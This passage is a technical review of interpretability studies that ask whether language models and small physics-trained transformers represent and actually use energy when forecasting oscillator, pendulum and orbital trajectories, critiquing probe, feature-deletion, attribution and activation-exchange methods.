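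The frequencies in the activity offer a sharper test for the chain. The example chain's two vibration patterns have frequencies of 2 and 3.46. The total kinetic and potential energies oscillate only at twice those frequencies, 4 and 6.93. The squared stretch of a single spring, or the squared velocity of a single mass, also oscillates at the sum and difference of the frequencies, 5.46 and 1.46. These extra oscillations cancel only when the terms are weighted by the right masses or stiffnesses and added. The 32 forecast steps are too few to tell the frequencies apart reliably, but the same vertical bar occurs at every step of the history, so the test could use the last 256 steps before the forecast. That would be long enough, and all the positions there are true.

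Held-out runs test whether a signal depends on stiffness in the right way. Suppose an experimenter fits a readout for V on oscillators with a mass of 1 and stiffnesses between 1 and 3, then tests it at a stiffness of 6. If the readout actually measures squared displacement, the fit will have multiplied that by a typical stiffness of about 2, so the readout will give about a third of the true V. The masses have to stay fixed in this test, because otherwise the missing scale could also cause errors.

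For total energy, the main rivals are amplitude and frequency. Liao and Cao treat a pendulum's turning point as equivalent to its energy, which works as long as every run uses the same pendulum. Matched runs with different stiffnesses break that equivalence:

| Run | Stiffness | Amplitude | Frequency | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
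| D | 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The mass is 1 throughout, and all prompts must use the same scale. A signal for total energy should have the same value in A and B, and a higher or lower value in both C and D. A signal for amplitude would have the same value in A and D, and a signal for frequency would have the same value in A and C.

Friction provides another test because it makes energy change within a run. Bao (2026; not the Bao of the heated-rod experiments), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, used friction to check a search for conserved quantities in DreamerV3, a network that predicts video. The search looked for a polynomial of the network's internal values that stayed constant within each pendulum video but differed between videos. In three networks trained on frictionless pendulums, the polynomial found had an absolute correlation with energy of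 0.967 to 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone was weak evidence of learning.

Bao then trained three networks on pendulums with light friction. All such pendulums end up at rest in the same position, so no smoothly varying quantity can stay constant along every path and still differ between paths. As expected, the search found no conserved quantity. For its best candidate, variation within videos made up at least 98% of the total variation in data not used for fitting, compared with about 1% or less without friction. Even a successful search doesn't show that the quantity is energy, because any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. E² would score as well as E, and a chain has other conserved quantities, such as its momentum and the separate energy of each vibration pattern.

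With Qwen3, an experimenter could distinguish energy from related quantities just by adding friction to the simulated trajectories in the prompt. If friction halves an oscillator's amplitude over the trajectory, its total energy falls to a quarter. By the end, a signal for the Lagrangian would swing about a quarter as widely, one for the phase would keep its full swing, one for amplitude would fall by half, and one for frequency would barely change. The friction should differ between runs, because otherwise any activity that declines steadily along the prompt would resemble a signal for energy.

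## Does the model use the energy-correlated activity when it predicts?

A signal inside Qwen3 could pass every test in the previous section and still have no effect on the forecast. To test for an effect, Song and colleagues deleted energy-correlated features in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they used gradients to estimate how much each coordinate contributes to the digits the model writes. Liao and Cao used a more direct test, replacing the energy of one state with that of another, but they applied it to networks trained on physics, not to a language model.

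### Readable but idle

Information can stay in the residual stream after the model has stopped using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying what happens inside neural networks, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a readout can find but later computation doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability* reports a case in image models. In their last layer, a readout accurately recovers the number of objects from the activity at those objects, but replacing that activity no longer changes the model's answer.

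A similar gap exists in Qwen3-14B, the model in the revised version of the energy study. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts that the models answered correctly, such as Paris being part of France, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They found a direction for each larger category and checked whether the activity at the word "Paris" best matched the France direction. Then they subtracted the France direction, added the Germany direction, and checked whether the model now rated "Germany" as more likely than "France".

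In Qwen3-14B, the readout picked the right category for plants and animals in 80% of cases, but the edit changed the answer as intended in only 12%. For organisations, the figures were 90% and 46%. The edit succeeded in 65% of the plant and animal cases in the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so the method can work better than this. Qwen3-14B had learned these facts, so it must have used the information in some form, but apparently not mainly along the directions that the readout found.

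*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* reports that selected internal representations in a Gemma model do control its answers to engineering questions. Whether a model uses a quantity it represents therefore has to be tested separately for each quantity and model.

One way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a readout to find a concept's direction, deleted the activity along it and measured how much performance dropped. *Decodability is Not Causality* notes their finding that how well a readout works need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

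### Deleting energy-correlated features

In the first version of the energy study, Song and colleagues zeroed the 1% of SAE features most correlated with energy (about 100 of 10,240). They did this in four blocks, with histories of 256 to 1,024 steps, and the forecast errors increased.

This would be good evidence of use if deleting equally many other features did less harm. Song and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also do not report what happens when the activity passes through the SAE with no features deleted, which matters because there are two ways to delete a feature. An experimenter can replace the original vector h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, minus the chosen features:

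h′ = ĥ − (sum of cᵢdᵢ over the deleted features)

Or the experimenter can subtract the features from the original vector:

h′ = h − (sum of cᵢdᵢ over the deleted features)

The first method also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. According to the revised version, even a small reconstruction error can change a digit. If the first version fed reconstructed vectors back into the model, some or all of the increase in prediction error could have come from the SAE.

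*Decodability is Not Causality* used subtraction in its experiment on true and false statements. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions would have caused a large disturbance, because their normalised squared error was 0.21. Deleting the features that the readout shared with the model's own ranking removed only 5.7% of the vector's length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from true to false and only 4 from false to true. General damage to the model would be less likely to push the answers in one direction.

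A fair comparison must match the deleted features on activity as well as number, because deleting a feature that is almost never active has little effect. In the same study, deleting 16 features chosen only for their alignment with the readout flipped 6.1% of the answers, while deleting 16 chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. Features that correlate strongly with energy are probably active at most steps of a trajectory, so the control features should have similar average activity but little correlation with energy.

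Zero is also an unusual value for an energy feature, since a vibrating chain always has some energy. Suppose a feature's activation averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero moves it five standard deviations below its mean, and such an unusual vector may disrupt the later blocks even if they don't use energy. Setting the feature to 5 at every step would remove the same information with a much smaller disturbance.

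The model writes a 32-step forecast using its own earlier digits as input, so one wrong digit early on can increase the error at every later step. Measuring only the effect on the next position would separate the deletion's direct effect from this accumulated error.

Deleting a feature can also fail to reveal information that the model uses. Liao and Cao trained a small network to output a quantity that depends on a pendulum's energy, then trained an SAE on the network's activity. One feature had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with that quantity. Deleting it changed the output seven times as much as deleting a random feature, but both effects were small (0.015 and 0.0022) because the information was spread over about 58 active features. Qwen3 could therefore be using energy even if deleting one energy feature had only a weak effect.

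### A deletion with controls

Another SAE study of in-context learning, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), included some of the missing comparisons. It examined how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards described in its prompt. In the first task, the model chooses left or right twice per round and receives points after the second choice. It plays 30 rounds, so it can learn which choices earn points.

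A standard algorithm for such tasks, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it calculates the temporal difference error,

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the first choice has an estimated value of 5. It earns no points but leads to a state where the best action is worth 9. With γ = 0.99, the error is 0.99 · 9 − 5 = 3.91. An algorithm that corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error then raises it from 5 to 5.39.

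Demircan and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model to Llama's choices and searched for SAE features that correlated with δ. The most strongly correlated feature in block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58. They replaced that block's output with the SAE's reconstruction, with this feature set to zero. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and the Q-learning model fitted its choices less well. Deleting the block's least correlated feature did not make the fit worse.

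In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent crossing a five-by-five grid. Deleting four features, each from a different block and with a correlation of at least 0.75, made the predictions significantly worse. Deleting the least correlated features in the same blocks hardly changed the predictions. These control deletions also went through the SAEs, so reconstruction error alone can't explain the difference.

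The controls could still be too weak, because the least correlated feature may also be one that is rarely active. Demircan and colleagues describe no control deletion for the third task, predicting words from a random walk around a network of 15 words. Deleting one feature in that task lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible is 25%, but reconstruction error could account for some of the drop. They repeated most of their analyses in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar behaviour and correlations, but did not repeat the deletions.

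Learning from rewards requires some signal that compares outcomes with expectations, but a spring's motion can be predicted without computing energy, because a linear rule on past positions is enough. The researchers also tested Q-learning against simpler explanations, such as repeating whichever action had led to the highest reward.

Restoring activity can provide stronger evidence than deleting it, because general damage to the model can explain a drop in performance but not a recovery. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* identifies a set of directions in the middle layers of language models and reports that removing them significantly degrades performance, while restoring them after a corruption recovers it. For springs, an experimenter could corrupt the history in the prompt, restore only the energy-correlated activity from the clean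 run, and measure how far the forecast moves back toward the clean run's forecast.

### Estimating contributions with gradients

The revised version of the energy study contains no deletion experiment in its main text. Song and colleagues also considered steering, which adds a direction to the model's activity to push its output towards a concept. They decided against it because physical quantities vary continuously, unlike most concepts steered in language models, and it is unclear how to construct a direction that moves the model along a physical scale.

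They instead calculated an attribution for each coordinate hⱼ of the residual stream:

attribution = hⱼ · ∂(log p)/∂hⱼ

where log p is the summed log-probability of the digits in the third mass's position. The derivative measures how much log p changes when the coordinate changes slightly. Multiplying it by hⱼ gives an estimate of how much log p would drop if the coordinate were zero and the others in that block stayed the same. One backward pass through the model provides the derivatives for all 5,120 coordinates, so this is much cheaper than deleting them one at a time.

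The analysis then relates attribution to correlation, separately for each block and physical quantity:

1. Rank the coordinates by their absolute correlation with the quantity.
2. Divide the ranking into groups of equal size.
3. Calculate each group's average absolute correlation and median attribution.
4. Fit a line through the groups and record its slope.

The fit uses the Theil-Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, to limit the influence of outliers. If five groups have correlations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and attributions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, the Theil-Sen slope is 10, while an ordinary least-squares fit gives 80.

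For valid forecasts, the largest positive slopes were in the middle blocks, where the correlations with the energies also peaked. For failed forecasts, the slopes were generally near zero. The slopes for the third mass's position x₃ and velocity v₃ were near zero in both groups, except for large fluctuations for v₃ in the lower blocks. Few coordinates in those blocks correlated with v₃, so the ranking was close to random. Song and colleagues conclude that the model uses its energy-related activity to forecast, while the position and velocity signals in the lower blocks passively reflect the input.

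The result for position shows a problem with that conclusion. The model forecasts positions from earlier positions, so it must use information about position. If the slope for x₃ is still near zero, a near-zero slope does not show that the model ignores a quantity. The information may be in a few coordinates that hardly affect their group's median, or in combinations of coordinates that each correlate weakly with x₃.

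A positive slope is ambiguous too, because attribution measures the contribution of a coordinate's whole value. At a correlation of 0.4, energy accounts for 16% of the coordinate's variation, and the forecast may depend on the other 84%. Attribution also includes any constant part of the coordinate. If a coordinate equals 10 plus an energy signal with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 99% of its attribution typically comes from the constant. Subtracting each coordinate's average before multiplying by the derivative would remove this part.

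The paper is also unclear about whether it measures signed or absolute attribution. Its formula takes the median of the signed products, but the paper interprets a positive slope as larger absolute attribution. A group with attributions of −3, 0 and 3 has a median of zero, the same as a group whose coordinates have no effect, although its median absolute attribution is 3.

### Where a first-order estimate goes wrong

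A derivative describes the effect of a small change, so it can poorly estimate the effect of removing a coordinate. Suppose the model outputs one of two digits, and the probability of the digit it outputs is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), where h is a single coordinate. At h = 3, the probability is 0.998. The derivative is small because the probability can barely rise further, so the attribution is only 0.015. But setting h to zero lowers the probability to 0.5, which reduces its logarithm by 0.69, about 47 times the attribution.

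This could explain the near-zero slopes for failed forecasts, which typically collapse to a nearly constant position. A model that keeps writing almost the same position may be nearly certain of its next digits. If log p refers to those digits, this near-certainty makes all the derivatives small, so the slope is close to zero whichever coordinates the model relies on. Comparing valid and failed forecasts made with equal confidence would test this explanation.

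The grouped fit is also limited because its slope describes a trend across thousands of coordinates, not the effect of the few that track energy best. Dropping the top tenth of groups from the fit makes this worse. With 32 coordinates per group, for example, there are 160 groups, and the top 16 by correlation contain 512 coordinates, including all 30 from the correlation plots. Dropping the top groups by attribution would instead exclude the coordinates that seem to matter most to the forecast. The Theil-Sen slope already tolerates about 29% outliers, so the extra robustness may not justify excluding these coordinates.

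Coordinates that respond strongly to the trajectory in general could also have both high correlations and high attributions. The near-zero slopes for x₃ and v₃ count against this explanation but do not rule it out, because x₃ and v₃ rise and fall at different rates from the energies. Repeating the analysis with energies swapped between runs would be a closer comparison. If the swapped energies also gave positive slopes in the middle blocks, the original slopes would not be specific to energy.

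The analysis also leaves out the most informative prediction, which is how the forecast should change. The attribution estimates how much a coordinate supports the digits the model wrote, but it doesn't show whether raising an internal value for energy would make the model forecast a wider swing.

### Exchanging energy between states

The overwriting test from the first section can make a prediction of that kind. If u is the direction of Liao and Cao's energy readout, scaled to length one, the test replaces the activity h(s) for one state with a mixture of h(s) and the activity h(s′) for the donor state:

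h′ = h(s) + [u · h(s′) − u · h(s)] u

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), h(s) = (5, 0) and h(s′) = (0, 10). Their components along u are 3 and 8, so the exchange adds 5u and gives h′ = (8, 4). Its component along u is now 8, and the component at right angles to u has not changed.

The network then completes one step from h′. If g is a number read from its output, the transfer correlation is

τ = corr(change in g, E(s′) − E(s))

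calculated over many pairs of states. As controls, Liao and Cao repeat the exchange along a random direction and along a readout fitted to shuffled energies. Both should give a τ near zero.

In the pendulum network from the first section, τ was −0.01 for the next state and 0.97 for the new output, which predicts the turning point. Two other networks, a recurrent network and a transformer, received part of the pendulum's history, which is closer to what a language model receives. Energy could be decoded with R² = 0.98 in both, and τ for the next state was 0.02. For the new output, τ was 0.79 in the recurrent network and 0.70 in the transformer.

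The pattern also appeared in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model pretrained to predict the solutions of physical equations. When it processed simulated fluid flows, a readout recovered their kinetic energy with R² = 0.92. The transfer correlation was 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a new output trained to report the energy.

### What the high values show

Liao and Cao conclude that whether a network uses energy depends on its training objective and not on what its activity contains. But the high values come from new outputs that have to draw on energy, as the first section noted. In the simplest case, the new output is the linear readout itself, g = w · h + b. The exchange then changes g by

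w · h(s′) − w · h(s)

which is exactly the difference between the two decoded energies. If the readout is accurate, τ has to be close to 1, whatever the original network does with energy.

The outputs in the study are small networks that can combine the activity in other ways, so a high τ is not guaranteed. But even a τ of 0.97 doesn't show that the pendulum network would have used energy for a task of its own.

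The size of the effect is also uncertain. A more conservative analysis of the pendulum gives 0.17 instead of 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.28. The paper also reports an impossible correlation of −1.02 for the momentum of a spring system, and gives −0.69 elsewhere for what appears to be the same case. The conclusion that the new outputs respond to energy doesn't depend on the exact figures, but comparisons of strength between networks do.

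### A zero that symmetry can produce

The near-zero values for the next state have a more serious problem, because τ can be zero even when a network uses energy. A hypothetical network could store the phase and energy of the example oscillator separately and calculate the position from both. Raising the energy from 0.5 to 2 would double the amplitude, so a forecast of 0.3 would become 0.6 and a forecast of −0.3 would become −0.6. These changes have opposite signs on either side of the resting point, so over a full cycle their correlation with the change in energy would be zero, even though every forecast depends on energy.

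A pendulum has the same symmetry between left and right. Liao and Cao measure the effect on one coordinate of the predicted next state, so their test could miss energy used in this way. Their comparison with random directions doesn't fix this, because it uses the slope between the same two changes, which also averages to zero.

Liao and Cao's own explanation of when the test gives zero supports this concern. They find that the next-state result depends on how the quantity is related to the output. Energy depends on the squares of velocities, so it has no linear relationship with them when positive and negative velocities are equally common, and τ is near zero. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities, so an exchange along its direction shifts the predicted velocities directly, and τ is far from zero. They conclude that the next-state test does not measure whether a quantity is useful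 to the network.

A better choice for g would be the energy calculated from the predicted state. In the hypothetical network, this energy would rise from 0.5 to 2 at every phase, so τ would be 1. In a network that does not use the energy direction, it would stay at 0.5. The magnitude of the change in the forecast would also reveal an effect, but it would not show that the forecast had moved to the donor's energy.

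Other evidence suggests that a network can predict the next state with little linearly readable information about energy. Liao and Cao trained one network to predict a wave at 32 points and another to output the wave's energy. A linear readout recovered the energy with an R² of only 0.13 from the first network, compared with 0.99 from the second.

### From small networks to Qwen3

Most of these networks receive the complete present state, so they don't need energy to predict the next one. Qwen3 receives rounded positions without velocities, so it has to work out from the history how the masses are moving. A summary of the motion, such as its amplitude or energy, could help the model reduce the effect of rounding, though it wouldn't need this summary if the positions were exact. The networks that read a history are more comparable to Qwen3, but they have fewer than 100,000 parameters and learned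 a single kind of system during training, whereas Qwen3 has to infer the masses and stiffnesses from each new prompt.

Swapping energy values inside Qwen3 would avoid this gap. An experimenter could fit a readout of energy at the vertical bar before the third mass's position, swap its value between runs with different energies, and let the model predict the next position. The continuous scale that made Song and colleagues doubtful about steering is not an obstacle here, because the donor run supplies the value and the experimenter doesn't have to choose how far to push along the direction. Changing the energy can shift the predicted position either way, so the test should compare each forecast with the one expected for the donor's energy at the same phase. No published study appears to have done this in a language model predicting a physical trajectory.

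## What do models that never read a physics text compute?

Qwen3's training text includes physics, so its energy-correlated activity could reflect a concept it learned from that text and retrieves when given a trajectory. A model trained only on trajectories can learn only from the numbers, so testing one shows how much of the evidence for energy could arise without physics texts.

### Small transformers trained on springs

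In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 simulated oscillators, each simulated for 65 time steps. The models had one to five layers and internal vectors with 2 to 32 coordinates. At every step, a model received the position and velocity of the mass and predicted the next pair. The journal version, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, explains that the inputs were raw numbers instead of tokens.

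The frequency, time step and starting state differed from series to series. Predictions improved with context, even at frequencies outside the training range, so the models were working out each oscillator's behaviour from its earlier steps. An exact rule for the next state is

x(n+1) = cos(ωΔt) · x(n) + (1/ω) sin(ωΔt) · v(n)

v(n+1) = −ω sin(ωΔt) · x(n) + cos(ωΔt) · v(n)

The four coefficients form the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), where A holds the coefficients of the equations of motion, in which x changes at the rate v, and v at the rate −ω²x. For the example oscillator, with ω = 2 and Δt = 0.1, the four coefficients are 0.9801, 0.0993, −0.3973 and 0.9801. A mass at rest at 0.5 therefore moves to 0.4900 and reaches a velocity of −0.199. Like the rule for positions alone, this rule doesn't use energy.

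Kantamneni and colleagues considered two other methods, which approximate this rule:

- A Taylor expansion uses the first few terms of 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …. As a sign of this method, they looked for (AΔt)³.
- A linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change. It needs AΔt.

Both are accurate only for short time steps, and the steps in the training data could be as long as a full cycle. For a mass that starts at rest at 0.5, a third-order Taylor expansion would predict a position of −1.97 after half a cycle, but the correct position is −0.5.

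### Four criteria for using a method

Each method needs a quantity that is neither an input nor an output, which Kantamneni and colleagues call its intermediate. They developed four criteria on a simpler task, predicting y = wx from examples, where the intermediate is w:

1. A linear readout recovers the intermediate from the model's activity.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
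3. A readout in the reverse direction, from the intermediate to the activity, accounts for most of the variation in that activity.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the model changes the output as the method predicts.

Even in this task, the model can answer correctly without computing w. Suppose the example is x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, and the model has to predict y for x = 0.6. It can get 0.3 by calculating w = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and multiplying by 0.6, or by tripling y because x has tripled.

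Small models often didn't encode w. When the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 in all 25 models, the change worked fully in 4, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. Some models encoded w², and after the change their outputs matched both 0.5 and −0.5, because squaring removes the sign.

The table gives the scores for the oscillators, with those for oscillators slowed by friction in brackets. The first and third rows show the highest R² among the models.

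| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| Tied to performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Explains the activity | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| Intervention succeeds | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a model's activity with the activity that the reverse readout predicted from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still cleared the low bar of predicting better than a constant guess at the average, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. The third row also favours the matrix exponential somewhat, because the matrix exponential has three different coefficients that vary between series, while the other intermediates have two.

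In a stricter test on two of the models, the researchers generated the activity that would correspond to a different time step (Δt), inserted it, and checked whether the predictions matched an oscillator sampled at that interval. The matrix exponential gave the best results, and changing the frequency led to the same conclusion. Song and colleagues' study lacks this kind of evidence.

With friction, the matrix exponential was only slightly ahead of the other methods, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activity. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may have used a method outside their list. They also point out that the time steps were shorter in this experiment, which makes approximations more accurate, and that decaying motion requires less precision. Yet models trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could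 also predict springs that return to rest without oscillating, so they had evidently learned something general that the criteria did not detect.

### Methods that only look encoded

The scores of 0.66 and 0.67 may not show that the models also encoded the intermediates of the two approximate methods. Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activity from the matrix exponential alone and applied the first and third criteria to it. The linear multistep and Taylor intermediates scored about as high as they had in the real models.

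This is because the three intermediates all depend on ω and Δt. In the example oscillator, two of the matrix exponential's coefficients are 0.0993 and −0.3973, and the corresponding entries of AΔt are 0.1 and −0.4. A readout that recovers one set will therefore also approximate the other. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the models used only the matrix exponential, though they can't exclude a mixture. They describe the control in only one direction, so it is unclear how well the matrix exponential would score in activity built from AΔt.

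Activity that represented only the frequency could likewise look like a partial encoding of total energy. If every mass is 1, the squared frequency alone has a correlation of 0.53 with total energy across the study's range of frequencies and starting states.

The Lagrangian can also arise without anything that calculates energy. Suppose a network has four units that apply ReLU to a single input each. Two respond to position, one on each side of the resting point, and two respond to velocity, one for each direction. Adding the position units and subtracting the velocity units, with velocity divided by ω, gives

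c = |x| − |v|/ω

For oscillators with the same mass and stiffness and with energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, c has an absolute correlation of 0.98 with T − V, 0.80 with both T and V, and zero with E. Combined with a separate signal for frequency, c would reproduce the order that Song and colleagues found in Qwen3. The network might not use the match with energy, as in Liao and Cao's pendulum network.

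An experimenter could apply the same control to Qwen3's energy correlations. The artificial vectors would have 5,120 coordinates, each a random mixture of ReLU functions of the recent positions and velocities. If the 30 best coordinates correlated with T, V and T − V as strongly as Qwen3's do, the correlations would show only that Qwen3 represents the motion. This baseline is more demanding than random values or an untrained network because the artificial vectors contain accurate information about the motion but are not designed to encode energy.

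### When the velocity is missing

Qwen3 receives positions without velocities, so it can't apply the matrix exponential directly. But the next position can be predicted from the last two, using a rule with the multiplier 2cos(ωΔt), or 1.960 in the example. This multiplier is the sum of the coefficients for x in the first equation and v in the second. It is a natural quantity to look for in Qwen3, but Song and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons.

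*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single transformer layer can do with such data. An attention head averages information from earlier tokens, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. The rule x(n+1) = 1.960 · x(n) − x(n−1) needs one positive and one negative weight, so a layer with only one head and no other components can't compute it, and its forecasts are too smooth. For a fixed frequency, two heads with opposite signs would be enough, and Qwen3 has many heads in each layer.

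In partially observed nonlinear systems, attention instead combined past values into a substitute for the full state, and the rest of the layer used this substitute to predict the next value. Duthé and colleagues note that training rewards accurate predictions and doesn't require the internal vectors to represent conserved quantities.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts motion well can apply the underlying physics to a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small new dataset to output the gravitational force on each planet.

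For our solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. For simulated systems, they searched for formulas that fitted the predicted forces and found a different, meaningless law in each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

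The comparison was partly unfair to the transformer because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from the positions. That mass has almost no effect on an orbit around a much heavier star. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one, which removes the mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the positions, and the fitted law was still wrong.

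In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), whose first author, Ziming Liu, also co-wrote the oscillator study, traced part of the problem to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The vectors for neighbouring bins were unrelated at the start of training, and after training a linear readout recovered positions from them with an R² of only 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, which kept small errors from building up.

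What these improved models represented depended on how much history they received:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues conclude that models given a short history become Newtonian and calculate forces, while models given a long history become Keplerian, fitting an ellipse and continuing it. The models with a long history also predicted more accurately. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026) that several internal models can do equally well when the only task is to continue orbits.

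These results come from linear readouts, without interventions. An R² of about 0.9 for the quantity that each model supposedly does not use shows how strongly a by-product can register. The match with force also follows in part from accurate prediction. For short time steps Δt, the acceleration is approximately

a(n) = [r(n+1) − 2r(n) + r(n−1)] / Δt²

where r is the planet's position. A model whose activity contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore makes the acceleration available to a linear readout, whether or not the model calculated a force.

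The Keplerian models show how energy can appear as a by-product. Among other quantities, they encoded the semi-major axis a, which is half the longest diameter of the ellipse. An orbit's energy per unit of mass is −GM/(2a), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. In this dataset, GM was 1 for every orbit and a was spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. Over that range, a has a correlation of 0.94 with the energy. A search for energy in these models would therefore probably find a close match, even though the models only fit the shape of the orbit.

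### Steering a fluid model

A model trained only on simulations can also contain directions that affect its predictions. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) studied Walrus, the fluid model in which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for enstrophy. The team subtracted the model's average activity on smooth flows from its average activity on flows with vortices. Adding the resulting direction during a prediction produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them. Directions for diffusion and simulation speed worked similarly.

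The vortex direction even turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction. Fear and colleagues see this as a sign that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. They point out that they had less reason to expect such concepts in Walrus than in a language model, because text, unlike numerical data, already contains human concepts.

Fear and colleagues present mostly images as evidence, and they do not report steering with random directions of the same size. They also intervened in the last block before the output, so the direction may have added the appearance of a vortex without changing how the model calculates the flow. In some tests, subtracting the direction inverted the pressure pattern, although weakening a vortex should have flattened it. They leave open whether the steered flows are physically realistic.

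### What carries over to a text-trained model

A model trained only on trajectories can develop activity that correlates with energy, so finding such activity in Qwen3 isn't evidence that the activity came from physics texts. A closer comparison would be a transformer trained only on spring trajectories in the same digit format as Song and colleagues' prompts. If its correlations with energy also peaked in the middle blocks, the peak would not require knowledge from text.

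A small transformer's particular method is less likely to carry over to Qwen3, because it was trained on a single kind of system. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the effect of history length applies. If it does, Qwen3, which received at least 32 time steps, would be more likely to represent properties of the whole motion, such as amplitude and frequency, than the forces at each moment.

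Three of the four criteria apply to Qwen3 with little change, but the requirement that an intermediate explain most of the activity does not. That requirement is reasonable for a vector with at most 32 coordinates, which has little room for other information. Qwen3's 5,120 coordinates carry a great deal of it, so a quantity could be essential to the forecast and still explain only a small part of their variation.

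The steering method could also work for a continuous quantity such as energy, despite Song and colleagues' doubts. Fear and colleagues obtained their speed direction by comparing simulations recorded at two frame rates. An experimenter could likewise subtract Qwen3's average activity on low-energy runs from its average activity on high-energy runs with the same masses and springs. Adding the difference to the model's activity should make the forecast swing more widely without changing its frequency, though this alone would not show whether the direction represents energy or amplitude.

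A model that has read physics texts doesn't necessarily apply them to numbers. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of planets in five simulated systems, with 450 positions each, and the force at ten of those positions. The prompt stated that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the remaining positions were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation must have appeared many times in their training data.

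## Was the quantity inferred from the numbers or retrieved from physics text?

No physics text contains the energy of one particular chain with randomly drawn masses and springs, so the amount has to come from the digits in the prompt. It is less clear where Qwen3 got the procedure that turns those digits into activity correlated with energy. There are three hypotheses:

- Inference from the numbers: the model builds the quantity from the digits, with no help from a concept it learned from text.
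- Retrieval: the prompt or the shape of the motion activates a concept from physics text, such as kinetic energy, and the digits supply the amount.
- By-product: the model computes something else, such as the phase or the squared displacement, which rises and falls with energy.

The table shows how the energy-correlated signal should respond to four changes.

| Change | Inference | Retrieval | By-product |
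|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits, but a finance label or none | Stays the same | Weakens, unless the digits alone activate the concept | Stays the same if the forecast does |
| A force law that conserves a different quantity | Follows the new quantity | Follows the textbook formula, or fades | Follows the same simple quantity as before |
| A longer history | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| No physics text in training | Remains | Disappears | Remains |

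Changing the label or the training data tests for retrieval. An experimenter can tell inference from a by-product only by changing the law or testing rival quantities directly. The answer could also differ between quantities. For example, the model might retrieve kinetic energy, while its match with total energy is a by-product.

### Digits alone, then digits with a description

In the first version of their study, Song and colleagues gave Qwen3 only digits, one coordinate at a time, and still found correlations with energy. If those correlations are real, they don't depend on a physics label. Qwen3 could still be retrieving the quantity from physics text, because the digits themselves can be a cue. A person who sees numbers rise and fall regularly may think of a spring or a pendulum.

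The revised prompt begins with "You are a physics simulator" and names the physical system before the first digit. The discussion in the revised version still describes the input as raw trajectories without external instructions, which is true only of the first version.

Comparing the two versions can't show what the description contributes, because much else changed between them, and neither includes a test that changes only the wording.

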